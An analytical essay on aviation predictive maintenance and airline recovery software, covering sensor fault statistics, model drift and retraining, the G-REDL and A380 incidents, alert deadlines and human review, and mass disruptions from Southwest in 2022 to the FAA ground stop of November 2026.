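Supporters of predictive maintenance argue that a model combining many readings can tolerate an error in any one of them. For independent sensor faults, this is right. Suppose an aircraft has three sensors measuring the same pressure, each wrong on one flight in 1,000, and the software uses the middle reading. At least two sensors have to be wrong at once to mislead it, and the chance of that is about

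3 × (10⁻³)² = 3 × 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's faults have a cause that affects all three, such as a wrong calibration table or water in a shared connector. Those faults alone mislead the software on 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, of flights. That is about 17 times the figure for independent faults, and adding more sensors of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Different kinds of sensor share fewer causes of failure, so comparing position with pressure is better than fitting three position sensors. They may still share an assumption about how the monitored part fails. On LN-OJF, oil debris and vibration were physically different measurements, but neither system could give a warning unless the damaged bearing shed enough metal or vibrated strongly enough. When engineers propose to replace an inspection with several sensors, they can test the proposal by listing, for each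 known failure, which readings should change and how long before the part fails. A failure with no such reading needs an inspection, a life limit or a different design. Sample inspections remain useful because the list will omit failures nobody has thought of.

Examining discarded parts can also reveal such failures. Fewer than one in ten of the Super Puma planet gears reached their intended service life, because workshops rejected the rest for damage. The Accident Investigation Board Norway found that Airbus Helicopters had not routinely examined the rejected gears to understand the damage. After the accident, the company examined nearly 500 and found dents or tiny pits on almost all of them.

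### When the fleet changes

Even if the sensors work properly and failures show up in their data, distribution shift can make a model's predictions wrong. An airline may open a route to a dusty airport, where dust makes healthy valves open more slowly. A software update may change when the aircraft commands the valve to open. A replacement sensor may read slightly higher than the old one, and a repaired valve may behave differently from a new one.

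Parts made to the same specification can also differ. Two suppliers made bearings for the Super Puma's planet gears to the same requirements. The gears that broke at Turøy and in the earlier G-REDL accident had bearings from the same supplier. From 2001 to 2016, that supplier's gears had about 2.8 times as many recorded cases of flaking per flight hour as the other's, including the two accidents. Nobody had made this comparison before Turøy. A model without the supplier as an input would have averaged the two rates.

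A drift test looks for such changes across the fleet. Suppose that, before a software update, the gap between measured and expected opening time averages zero for healthy valves, with a scatter of 0.3 seconds. After the update, the airline takes one flight from each of 36 aircraft and finds an average gap of 0.15 seconds. The test statistic is

z = 0.15 ÷ (0.3 ÷ √36) = 3

If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 0.27 per cent of the time. A delay of 0.15 seconds adds only 0.5 to a single valve's score, so it would pass unnoticed, but it raises the chance that a healthy flight scores above 3 from about 0.13 to 0.62 per cent, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the update had instead made valves open 0.15 seconds faster, a valve slowing by 0.01 seconds per flight would reach the alert threshold 15 flights later than before.

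Each flight in the sample should come from a different aircraft, because 36 flights by the same aircraft would mostly reflect that aircraft's own peculiarities. Frequent testing also produces false warnings, and an airline that tested 100 features every day at this level would get about 99 of them a year. It could use a stricter limit for routine tests and keep the more sensitive one for the days after a known change.

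Drift tests also cannot detect a change in what the same readings mean, because they compare the model's inputs with past inputs. The modified 737 MAX valve, for example, could produce normal-looking readings until it failed in its new way. Engineers therefore need to hear directly about modifications, repairs and supplier changes, and to check recent missed failures, rather than wait for the input data to change.

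### When retraining calls for fresh approval

Retraining the model on recent flights, the obvious response to drift, can make a fault part of the model's baseline for normal behaviour. If all the valves in a fleet are wearing at a similar rate, each monthly retraining will shift that baseline towards slightly slower valves, and the model may never issue an alert. Before retraining, the developer should find out why the data changed, and should test every version on a fixed set of flights with valves known to be healthy or failing.

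An airline can decide for itself when to replace the old version of a model used only as advice, but approval of a model with maintenance credit is based on evidence about a particular version. The FAA's circular does not mention retraining, but it treats an alert level as a value set during certification. If retraining changes which valves trigger an alert, it has in effect changed that value, even if the threshold is still 3.

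On that reading, correcting a known offset after a sensor replacement could follow a procedure the regulator had already accepted, provided the corrected scores matched the old ones on the fixed test set. New training data, new inputs or a new aircraft type would need new evidence and normally new approval. The airline should run the old and new versions on the same flights and examine the cases where only the old one issued an alert, because versions that agree on 99 per cent of flights may still disagree on every flight with a failing valve.

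Approving every retraining would be slow, and an outdated model can be dangerous too. A regulator could instead approve the retraining procedure in advance, including its data checks, tests and limits on how much the results may change. Until the new version passes, the airline would return to the inspection interval it used before it had maintenance credit.

### Who can change the data, and who can read them

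When a mechanic may release an aircraft based on a sensor reading, anyone who can alter that reading can affect whether the aircraft flies. The FAA expects airlines to protect data used to determine airworthiness much as they protect electronic maintenance records. Aircraft with external connections may also need a network security programme.

Accidental changes to the data are a concern, as well as attacks. An employee who corrects a calibration value in the wrong table could shift the readings for a whole fleet, whereas a broken sensor affects one aircraft. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a file since the aircraft created it, but they cannot show that the original reading was right, and they do not protect later calculations. An airline therefore also needs to restrict who may change formulas and thresholds, log each change, and be able to recalculate an old result from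 the original data.

Checking sensor data is difficult for an airline when another company holds it. The FAA allows manufacturers and third parties to do the analysis, but says the design approval holder should give the airline a way to decode all the measured data into ordinary engineering units. Without this, a supplier could tell an airline that a valve is healthy and the airline would have no means of checking. The FAA guidance does not give airlines a right to inspect the supplier's model or training data. An airline would have to secure that right in its contract, along with notice of any new version of the model and a copy of its own records if it changes supplier.

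Having a second copy of the data proved useful after the Turøy helicopter accident. The flight recorder stopped about a second after the first sign of trouble, but the monitoring system's memory card held more than 12 additional seconds of data. Airbus Helicopters analysed the earlier vibration data from a backup that CHC had kept.

Other evidence was harder to obtain. The Accident Investigation Board Norway waited two to six months for some certification documents from EASA, and Airbus Helicopters offered to let investigators read sensitive ones at its premises. The board asked the European Commission and ICAO, the UN's aviation body, to examine how to guarantee investigators effective access. If a machine-learning model were involved, investigators would also need the exact version in use on the day of the accident, its inputs and its thresholds. If the supplier had since retrained the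 model and kept only the latest version, nobody could establish why the earlier version had issued no alert.

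## Whether engineers catch what the model gets wrong

An airline that uses a predictive maintenance model counts on its engineers to correct the model's mistakes. They can correct a false alert by inspecting the part, but when the model misses a failure, they have no reason to look. Engineers can also mishandle a correct alert by misreading it, taking it to the wrong specialist or acting too late. Engineers misread an alert before a fatal helicopter accident in 2009, and in 2012 an Airbus A380 engine failed on the next flight after an alert.

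### From an alert to a decision

If the anti-ice valve triggers an alert as the aircraft taxis to the gate, up to five groups may have to deal with it, and each can make a decision that the previous one cannot.

| Who | What they may decide | What they need to know | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, at the airline or a supplier | Whether to pass the alert on, and how urgently | Sensor history, data quality, recent work on the part | Often only until the next departure |
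| Maintenance control | Whether to hold the aircraft, order an inspection or plan a repair | The analyst's assessment, open deferrals, where the aircraft will be | Until the next departure or the alert's deadline |
| Authorised engineer | Whether the aircraft is fit to fly | The state of the part, and what the manual requires | Until the aircraft is due out |
| Design approval holder | Whether engineers may depart from the manual | Inspection results and the reasons for the request | Hours, if an aircraft is waiting |
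| Regulator | Whether to accept that departure, or order action on a whole fleet | The design approval holder's analysis, reports from other airlines | Days to months |

Under the FAA's guidance, an analyst without a mechanic's or repairman's certificate can only advise. In Europe, the engineer works for a maintenance organisation approved under EASA's Part 145 rules, which must follow the approved maintenance programme and manuals. Within those limits, the engineer can decide without asking the manufacturer.

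Departing from the manual takes longer. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes the procedure at Eurocopter, now Airbus Helicopters. The operator submitted a detailed justification, which support and design staff reviewed. If they agreed, they issued a dispensation, signed by an engineer whom EASA had approved to do so. The operator then needed its own national authority's approval to use the dispensation. Bond Offshore Helicopters once used this procedure after finding metal particles in a gearbox away from base. It did as much of the required work as it could there, then got permission to fly the helicopter home for the rest.

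A telephone call or email to the manufacturer is quicker but produces only advice, and the engineer who acts on it remains responsible for the decision. The airline also has to set its own deadline for answering an alert, and the time available can be very short. The helicopter G-REDL spent 46 minutes on the ground between trips on the morning Bond's engineers first saw an alert from it.

### The particle in G-REDL's gearbox

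Bond flew G-REDL, a Super Puma, between Aberdeen and the North Sea oil platforms. Its main gearbox had planet gears like those of LN-OJF, the helicopter lost at Turøy seven years after G-REDL. A magnetic detector near these gears could register a warning of metal particles, but the pilots had no display for it. Engineers saw the warning only after copying the monitoring system's memory card to a computer on the ground.

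The first warning came at 14:43 on 24 March 2009, and the system had recorded 667 by the end of the day. Nobody at Bond saw them. The card held about ten hours of data and the rotors had run for longer, so the card was probably full and did not close down properly. When that happened, the ground computer copied all the data but displayed no alerts.

The next morning G-REDL finished its first trip at 08:22, with 76 more warnings, and began another at 09:08. Engineers noticed the alert only after the helicopter had left. The pilots from the first trip had reported nothing unusual, so the engineers let the second trip continue but took the helicopter off the rest of the day's programme.

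When the helicopter returned, at about 11:40, engineers inspected all the gearbox detectors and found no metal. But the data card held 94 new warnings, so the engineer analysing the data went to the hangar, removed the detector again and found one flake, 2.88 mm long and 0.8 mm wide. He did not consider this unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head and its housing on 1 March and the same job had left particles in other gearboxes. He told his supervisor, and Bond began planning to replace the gearbox.

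The manual then required engineers to remove the epicyclic module, the part of the gearbox that contains the planet gears, and collect any particles from a ring of magnets inside, but nobody did this.

The engineers had also noticed an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear, and they telephoned Eurocopter's monitoring specialists about it. Bond's engineer said he had told Eurocopter about a particle on the epicyclic detector, but Eurocopter's specialist understood that Bond had found several particles in the main module, lower in the gearbox, and passed this on by word of mouth to a gearbox specialist. Eurocopter assumed that Bond had already carried out the tasks in the manual. Eurocopter had a form for such queries, which Bond used for another helicopter that day, but nobody filled one in for G-REDL.

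Bond called again at 16:56, and Eurocopter confirmed its advice by email 27 minutes later. It recommended a general procedure for identifying metal particles, followed by a check of a nut on the rotor brake. Eurocopter said there was "no need to ground the aircraft" if there was less than 50 mm² of metal and nothing else was abnormal.

Bond's engineers drained and filtered the oil and found no more metal. The flake had come from the planet gear that later broke. The engineers compared it with the written descriptions in the procedure, which had no photographs, and mistook it for silver or cadmium plating, which the procedure classed as unimportant. They declared the gearbox serviceable and cancelled its replacement. As a precaution, they decided to inspect the detectors at every shutdown for the next 25 flying hours. They continued the inspections for 31 hours and found nothing.

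On 1 April, about 36 flying hours after the discovery, the gear broke up over the North Sea. The monitoring system recorded a new particle warning three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but the pilots could not see it. The co-pilot told Bond by radio that the helicopter was serviceable, and two and a half seconds later the first cockpit warning appeared. The main rotor came off about 20 seconds after that, and all 16 people on board died.

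### How asking for help went wrong

Jarvis and Sleight, inspectors at the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), named the handling of the flake as a contributory factor. They concluded that the missed inspection might have revealed more particles, but not that it would have prevented the accident. Two dents in the flake suggested that the module contained other debris.

The engineers made mistakes, but the limits they worked to were also too lenient for this kind of failure. Even if they had correctly identified the flake as steel, the procedure would have required only close monitoring for 25 flying hours, unless the metal on the magnets exceeded the 50 mm² limit. That is roughly what Bond did anyway. By the time of the Turøy accident, a single particle of 2 mm² was enough to require removal of the gearbox. A rectangle with the flake's dimensions has an area of 2.3 mm².

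Consulting the manufacturer, Eurocopter, seems to have made matters worse. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the flake had been the only sign, Bond's engineers would probably have followed the manual without calling anyone. The flake, the repeated warnings and the vibration trend together looked like a complex problem, so the engineers asked for help and then treated Eurocopter's answer as a complete list of what to do. The vibration trend later turned out to be an error in the ground system, so a false alert had helped divert them from the right response to a real one. An airline that measures the harm from false alerts only by counting needless removals would miss cases like this.

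The manufacturer's involvement adds little protection if the specialist never sees the original evidence. News of the flake went from Bond's engineer to a monitoring specialist and then to a gearbox specialist, whose advice came back by email. If each of these three steps has a 95 per cent chance of correctly passing on where the metal was found, the final advice concerns the right part of the gearbox 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). A photograph of the flake, labelled with the detector it came from, would have given everyone the same facts.

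A better model would not have helped either. After the accident, GE Aviation analysed G-REDL's vibration data with a method that learns normal vibration from a fleet of healthy gearboxes. The method had outperformed conventional thresholds in trials for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, but it found no sign of G-REDL's failing gear. If Bond had been using it on 25 March, the healthy score would have given the engineers one more reason to think the flake was harmless.

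### When a false alarm is the likeliest explanation

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Either can affect an engineer who isn't careless. If most particles found after a rotor-head replacement are left over from the work, an engineer who assumes so will usually be right and will keep seeing the assumption confirmed.

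The assumption becomes weaker as time passes, though. Suppose 95 of every 100 such particles are left over from the work and five come from failing gears. Nine in ten of the leftover particles appear within 100 flying hours, but only half of those from failing gears do. Among the particles that appear later, 9.5 are then leftovers and 2.5 come from gears:

share from failing gears = 2.5 ÷ (9.5 + 2.5) ≈ 21%

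These numbers are invented, but G-REDL's flake did appear late, about 114 flying hours after mechanics had replaced the rotor head. The system had recorded no particle warnings until 24 March. An engineer who remembers that these particles are usually harmless may not ask how long ago the work was done.

The warnings that were not displayed on 24 March show how automation bias can arise without anyone trusting a wrong prediction. After a faulty shutdown, the screen showed no alerts, just as it would for a healthy gearbox. The ground computer did give signs of a problem. It recorded the same start and end time for a helicopter that had flown all day, and it printed no health report. Bond and other operators had seen the fault before, but according to Bond nobody knew its full consequences until the investigation.

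A second person might have examined the detectors independently, because G-REDL was due for a routine 25-hour check that day and another engineer had the job of inspecting them. The engineer who had found the flake had already removed one detector, so he offered to inspect the rest himself. This was an efficient way to share the work, but it meant that the person who already thought the particle harmless did both inspections.

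Scheduled inspections can catch problems that monitoring misses. In July 2010, engineers doing a routine check of another Bond Super Puma, G-REDN, found metal on all three gearbox detectors, although the system had recorded no warnings. They removed the gearbox, and the workshop found failed bearings. In March 2011 they found small particles in the replacement gearbox. After consulting the manufacturer, they monitored it closely for 25 flying hours and found nothing more. But a routine inspection 87 flying hours after the first discovery found three more particles, so the clean period of close monitoring had not shown that the problem was over.

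### The A380 engine awaiting inspection

Emirates' engineers had much less time. On 11 November 2012, one of the airline's A380s was climbing out of Sydney for Dubai when the crew heard a bang and one of the four engines shut down. They jettisoned fuel and returned safely to Sydney. Parts of a turbine nozzle, a ring of fixed vanes that directs hot gas onto the turbine blades, had overheated and broken away.

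*Engine failure involving Airbus A380, A6-EDA* (ATSB, 2013) describes an engine failure on an Emirates aircraft flying to Dubai, where the engine was due to be inspected. On the previous flight, trend monitoring by the engine's manufacturer, Engine Alliance, had detected a change in its performance, and the company had sent Emirates an urgent notice. The readings had not reached the level that would have required an immediate inspection, and the notice allowed Emirates to wait until the aircraft returned to Dubai, its main base.

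The ATSB attributed the problem to the alert limits, which did not leave enough opportunity to inspect the engine before it could fail. Nobody had ignored or overruled the alert. Engine Alliance then changed the system to send alerts earlier. According to the ATSB's *Engine trend monitoring limits*, the new system would have issued a notice marked "Urgent – Prior to next flight" two flights before the one on which the engine failed. The actual notice came one flight later than that, but it would still have been in time if it had required an inspection before the next departure.

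An inspection would have helped only if engineers had examined the turbine, where the damage began. The notice concerned the efficiency of the high-pressure compressor, which is in front of the turbine, but engineers found no significant damage to the compressor when they dismantled the engine. An alert can correctly indicate that an engine is deteriorating but lead engineers to inspect the wrong part.

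Trend monitoring worked better on other engines of the same type. Between 21 October and 14 November 2012, it led engineers to make unscheduled inspections of three of them, and all three had damaged nozzles. The ATSB considered the episode evidence that real-time engine monitoring is valuable. It also judged the risk to the A380 relatively low, because the engine had contained the failure and Emirates' procedures for managing the shutdown had worked.

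It is less clear how well the new limits will work. Engine Alliance used this failure to refine them, so the fact that they would have caught it is only weak evidence that they will catch the next one. The ATSB's account of the change does not include the number of sound engines that the new limits would also have grounded. In January 2013 the FAA also ordered repeated borescope inspections of the older nozzles, with the first due within 50 flights for an engine that had at least 1,450 flights. The FAA took about two months to act, which is quick for a whole fleet but far too slow for responding to a single alert.

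### Setting the deadline before the alert

Emirates' case shows why an airline should work out an alert's deadline from how soon the part might fail. The time needed to deliver the data, review the alert and get the aircraft to a suitable place for the work has to fit within the shortest likely warning:

delivery + review + access ≤ shortest likely time to failure

A valve that a model expects to last 60 more flights, with a standard deviation of 15, has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing within about 14 flights. If the aircraft makes four flights a day, a day's delay in delivering the data uses up four of those 14, and a day's review uses another four. Mechanics then have six flights, or a day and a half, to inspect the valve. An instruction to inspect within ten days would allow 40 flights, and the valve has about a 9 per cent chance of failing within that many. An airline might accept that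 risk if the failure would only delay a flight, but not if it would be dangerous.

The rule must also define what starts the clock. A score above the threshold should start it, and so should missing data. A check for health reports that failed to print would have led Bond to the 667 warnings a day earlier. Physical evidence, such as metal in the oil, should start the clock whatever the model's score. So should a second alert on a part whose first alert an engineer has already closed.

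For each trigger, the rule should name the task in the manual that engineers must do first. They could still call the manufacturer, but the task would stay open until someone signed for it. On 25 March, the removal of the epicyclic module would have stayed open even though Eurocopter's email did not mention it.

A language model that searches maintenance manuals could help engineers find the right task. If Bond's engineer had typed "particle on the epicyclic detector", a good tool would have found the instruction to open the module. But if someone had entered what Eurocopter's specialists understood, that there were several particles in the main module, the same tool could have given a fluent answer that was accurate for that description but didn't apply to the particle actually found. It could also have repeated the engineers' mistake if it had only their description of the flake and the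 manual's ambiguous text to work from. An airline should test such a tool on incomplete and mistaken descriptions as well as clear ones, and count how often it prompts the engineer for the particle's location before recommending anything. The tool should always show the original page of the manual so the engineer can check that the task applies.

### Who may overrule an alert, and what happens if nobody answers

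Holding an aircraft should be easier than releasing it. Anyone handling the alert, including the analyst, could be allowed to hold the aircraft, but only an authorised engineer could close an alert without the inspection it calls for. To do so, the engineer should have evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement taken at the valve. If the predicted failure would be dangerous, a second engineer who has not worked on the problem should examine the same evidence and agree. A controller responsible for keeping flights on time should not be allowed to close an alert. The manufacturer's advisers could add tasks, but would need a formal dispensation to remove one.

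After the accident, Bond added much of the necessary record-keeping to its procedures. A technical query to a manufacturer must now include the work done so far, its results, manual references and, where possible, pictures. Staff must confirm every conversation in writing and involve the organisation that manages the aircraft's continuing airworthiness. An airline using a predictive maintenance model would also need to record the model's version and score, who closed the alert and why.

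The record should also include what the workshop later finds. Jarvis and Sleight noted that there was no formal process for sending these findings back to operators, and recommended one. Without these findings, an engineer who closes an alert on a failing part may never learn of the mistake, particularly if another airline or a repair shop finds the damage months later.

The person who needs to answer may also be unavailable. Eurocopter's representative in Aberdeen, for example, was away on 25 March. The rule therefore needs a default for when the deadline passes without an answer, and the lack of an answer must never count as permission to fly. For a dangerous failure, engineers should carry out the manual task in full, and the aircraft should stay on the ground if they cannot.

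Applying this default to every alert would be unworkable. An airline with 22 models and 18 false alerts a day would soon have much of its fleet waiting for engineers to reply. If a failure would only cost money, an unanswered alert can wait until the next scheduled inspection, provided that inspection still exists. The airline has to sort alerts into these two groups in advance, by the consequences of the failure, because an engineer with an aircraft due out in 46 minutes has a strong reason to choose the less demanding group.

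### Whether commercial pressure defeats the review

Some people regard human review as the main safeguard because an engineer can examine the part, knows its history and is personally responsible for the signature. Sceptics reply that the engineer's employer loses money whenever an aircraft stays on the ground, and that the signature will become a formality.

G-REDL is a poor example for the sceptics' argument about commercial pressure. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) lists 52 findings, none of which mentions such pressure. Bond leased its gearboxes from Eurocopter for a fixed charge per flying hour, so it could replace one early without extra expense. It took the helicopter off the day's programme before anyone had found metal, and it planned to replace the gearbox until the engineers misidentified the metal flake. There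 may still have been some commercial pressure, because the replacement would have come from another helicopter undergoing heavy maintenance, and a helicopter in the hangar earns nothing. But the engineers seem to have been trying to solve the problem, and they used the wrong information.

Cost had a clearer influence much earlier. In 1986 Aerospatiale, Eurocopter's predecessor, told operators that it no longer supported laboratory analysis of gearbox oil, which can reveal particles too small for a magnetic detector to catch. It argued that waiting for the conventional warnings never put an aircraft at risk, while early removals added costs and were sometimes unjustified. Operators could continue the analysis, but Aerospatiale refused warranty claims based on its early results. The AAIB concluded that oil analysis might have helped to identify the deterioration in G-REDL's gearbox, but engineers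 had no such results to consider on 25 March 2009, whatever pressure they were under.

Even with more evidence, engineers would have needed clear limits and careful work. In 1980 a related helicopter, a Puma, crashed in Brunei after a similar planet gear failure. Its gearbox had shed large amounts of metal for weeks, but the operator misinterpreted the allowed limit. The operator also had the oil analysed, but in a way that gave no meaningful results. Investigators later re-examined those results and found that the method could have given a timely warning.

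Commercial considerations can therefore affect safety through the choice of tests, alert limits and deadlines, long before an engineer signs for an aircraft. That makes it more important to settle those choices in advance and have someone outside the operations department approve them. The engineer's review is still useful, because engineers with the part in hand, a clear task and enough time can correct many false alerts and act on true ones. But they can do little about a failing part that triggers no alert, so an airline seeking maintenance credit should not count their review as a substitute for the inspection it wants to drop.

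An airline can also measure how well its own review works by inserting realistic test alerts on busy days, some with missing data or a misleading second alert. It would stop each test before anyone disturbs an aircraft, and record whether the right facts reached an authorised engineer before the deadline and whether that engineer chose the right task. It would need 29 successful tests in a row to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the process works at least 90 per cent of the time, and the claim would cover only the kinds of alert it had tested.

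## Whether recovery software stays safe in a mass disruption

An engineer with one alert and a clear deadline can often reach the right decision. This is harder in a mass disruption because a recovery solver may change hundreds of flights at once, and the crew planners, dispatchers and captains who would catch its mistakes have only minutes to check each flight. Four disruptions since 2022 give some evidence of what happens in these conditions, but most of what has been published is about cancelled flights and stranded passengers, and little is about safety.

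### Southwest in December 2022

Southwest Airlines is usually said to have cancelled 16,900 flights around Christmas 2022, though its pilots' union counted about 16,700. The union's president gave the US Senate a day-by-day account in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), and blamed years of neglected technology. The union is not neutral, because it negotiates pilots' contracts and had long criticised the scheduling software, but its account of how the software failed largely agrees with what the airline's executives said.

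Southwest used separate tools for aircraft and crews. Its in-house program, Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. SkySolver, a GE Aerospace product, then looked for crews, planning pilots and cabin crew independently. In KLM's tests, planning the aircraft first caused a similar problem on a small scale, leaving crews unable to follow the plan.

On the night of 21 December, a blizzard hit Denver, with temperatures of about −22°C. The next day Southwest began cancelling many flights shortly before departure. Its crew schedulers had already planned the following day around the delays and the rest that crews needed, and the late cancellations forced them to start again. By the 23rd, Baker was producing plans that did not match the crews available. Over the next two days, crew scheduling told the dispatchers that it could not handle any more inquiries.

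A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose schedulers and their software can rework 120 crew assignments an hour, while late cancellations disrupt 200 an hour. After six hours, 480 assignments are waiting, and a crew joining the queue will wait four hours for a new assignment. By then its next flight may have left or been cancelled, so some of the work is wasted and the queue grows faster.

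Southwest then lost track of its crews. Pilots trying to report their location spent hours on hold, so the schedulers' records became even less accurate. On 26 December the airline decided to cut its schedule by more than half until the 29th. In Murray's view this created more mismatches between crews and aircraft, because cancelling a flight also stops its crew from reaching their next aircraft. Southwest flew 517 empty flights during the breakdown, and between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. Very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer when they were cancelled.

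Southwest's executives disagreed about how much to blame the software. The chief operating officer told staff that matching crews with aircraft "could not be handled by our technology", and that schedulers were doing it by hand. The chief executive later said that the disruption was not a technology event, but that it had left the software "having to solve problems that were already in the past". Both statements can be true if SkySolver worked as intended but received more changes than it was designed to handle. Murray adds that other airlines used the same product during the storm without trouble, which suggests that how Southwest combined and supplied its tools mattered more than SkySolver's search method.

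### What the US government examined

The US Department of Transportation penalised Southwest $140 million for failing to give prompt refunds, flight notifications and adequate customer service. The department's *Consent Order* (2025), which amends the settlement, contains no finding on fatigue, duty limits or maintenance. That does not clear the airline on any of them, because the findings came from a consumer protection office and the case was about how Southwest treated its passengers.

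The amended order waived the last $11 million of the penalty because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its control centre, partly on software to improve aircraft and crew recovery. The department cited the airline's rise from sixth to third among ten large US airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for completing flights. These rankings cover nine months and mostly reflect ordinary days, so they are weak evidence of how the new software would cope with another blizzard, and they do not measure whether its plans are safe.

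### Delta in July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Several US airlines cancelled flights, but Delta took longer to recover than its main rivals and cancelled about 7,000 over five days. Delta said that one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes after the shutdown. Even after restarting its computers, Delta still had to work out where its crews were and how many duty hours they had left. Southwest had a similar bottleneck, though its disruption began with a different fault.

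Delta still seems to have had trouble assigning crews in 2026. View from the Wing's *Delta’s Internal Summer Plan To Stop Cancellations Snowballing*, a blogger's summary of a leaked plan, describes a system so slow that flights could stay without a pilot even when one was available. Delta's remedies included more reserve pilots, more crew trackers, better scheduling tools and more time for overnight maintenance. The plan concerned that year's disruptions, so it does not explain the events of 2024, but it suggests that Delta saw both spare capacity and software as part of the solution.

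### IndiGo and the new duty limits

IndiGo's problem began with its schedule. India tightened its pilot duty rules in two phases, and Rediff's *DGCA Exempts IndiGo Amid Flight Disruptions* reports that the second, from 1 November 2025, limited each pilot to two night landings. Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo, the country's largest airline, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 (Business Today, 2026).

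An inquiry for the Indian regulator, the DGCA, blamed IndiGo's over-optimised operations, poor preparation for the rules, weak software support and management failings. The inquiry found that IndiGo had designed crew rosters to maximise duty periods, according to Deccan Herald. The airline had already admitted to misjudgement and planning gaps, PTI reported.

The criticism of the rosters matters for any solver that minimises cost, because spare crews add cost but are needed only when something goes wrong. The Federal's *IndiGo boosts pilot crew buffer as exemption from FDTL rules ends today* reports that the airline raised its buffer of spare pilots from zero in December to 3 per cent in February. Suppose an airline needs 1,000 crews a day and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of being unavailable. An average of 20 will be missing, and a 3 per cent buffer of 30 spare crews will be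 enough on about 99 days in 100. But if a storm strands a tenth of the crews, 100 will be missing and the buffer will cover fewer than a third of them.

On 5 December the DGCA exempted IndiGo's Airbus A320 fleet from some limits on night duty and night operations until 10 February 2026, Asianet Newsable reported. The regulator also withdrew a rule that stopped airlines from substituting leave for weekly rest, according to The South First. It said the exemption "in no way amounts to dilution of safety requirements". India's pilots' association objected. It claimed that the DGCA had promised in November not to grant exemptions for commercial reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test*.

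The regulator's position is hard to accept as stated. If the night limits protect against fatigue, suspending them reduces the margin of safety unless something else compensates. The DGCA reviewed IndiGo's operations during the exemption, but a review does not measure how tired the pilots were. The regulator later fined the airline 222 million rupees, or about $2.45 million. According to News On AIR's figures, 92 per cent of that was a daily penalty for the 68 days from 5 December to 10 February, the same period as the exemption.

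### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures across the United States from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Its telecommunications network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of its 22 centres for high-altitude traffic. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

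The FAA's preliminary explanation for the nationwide ground stop is improper installation and configuration. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was connecting a new router in Arkansas to a fibre-optic line that had an undetected fault. The FAA's administrator told Congress that the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* also gives L3Harris's account that two types of router were incompatible after an upgrade from copper to fibre. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

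Neither explanation involves AI. The FAA had begun to introduce SMART, a planning tool that uses AI, but said the tool does not feed the air traffic control system and had nothing to do with the failure. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported the same day that the tool's maker also denied any connection.

Airlines cancelled about 12,460 flights that Friday, though the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations. On Saturday they cancelled more than 6,600 of 41,000 flights, or about 16 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026). Estimates of Sunday's cancellations range from about 1,300 to 2,300, depending on the tracking company. By Monday American Airlines expected a largely normal schedule, and Delta expected only some further delays and cancellations,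 according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. flights approach normal after a weekend of ground stop disruptions*.

This was much faster than Southwest's recovery in 2022, but the problem was also easier because the stop had a definite end and the airlines' own systems kept working. Business Standard reports that 670 of at least 827 diverted flights returned to their departure airport, where the crew and aircraft were at least in a familiar place. The quick recovery therefore doesn't prove that the airlines' software had improved.

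### Whether safety suffered as well as service

Cancelling a flight inconveniences passengers but does not endanger them, and some cancellations happen because a safety limit has worked. For example, an airline that runs out of rested pilots should cancel flights. To find out whether safety declined, an investigator would need to examine the flights that departed.

| Disruption | What slowed recovery | Public evidence on safety margins |
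|---|---|---|
| Southwest, 2022 | Crew planning fell behind late cancellations | Union estimate of over 1,000 pilots on duty for more than 15 hours |
| Delta, 2024 | Crew tracking could not keep up | No figures on duty hours or fatigue |
| IndiGo, 2025 | No spare pilots under new duty limits | Regulator suspended some night limits for 68 days |
| US airlines, 2026 | Aircraft and crews in the wrong places | No figures on duty hours or fatigue |

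The estimate for Southwest, about one in ten of the union's pilots, is the most direct evidence of tired crews. Murray links the long days to a rise in fatigue calls, in which pilots tell the airline they are too tired to fly. A Southwest vice-president also cited fatigue rates in a memo at the time, but he blamed them for the disruption.

The estimate does not prove that anyone broke the law. US rules limit a normal two-pilot crew to nine to 14 hours of flight duty, depending on the start time and number of flights, and allow up to two more hours in unforeseen circumstances. Time spent travelling home as a passenger after the last flight does not count towards the limit. Some of the pilots may also have spent much of their 15 hours waiting in a terminal, which is tiring but less dangerous than landing an aircraft after 15 hours on duty.

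The FAA probably has better evidence, because US airlines must report to it, within ten days, any flight duty period that exceeds the normal limit by more than 30 minutes. Publishing the daily totals for December 2022, July 2024 and November 2026 would show how often crews needed the extra time, though not how tired they were.

There is even less evidence from November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Delta Pilots' Fatigue Calls Show Safety Protocols Working* (2026) describes reports that three Delta first officers declared themselves too tired to fly on 23 November, the day after a separate failure of one of the airline's systems. Some details are in dispute, and nobody has confirmed a link between the failure and the calls. A blogger estimates that Delta normally gets three to 12 such calls a day, so three would not be unusual.

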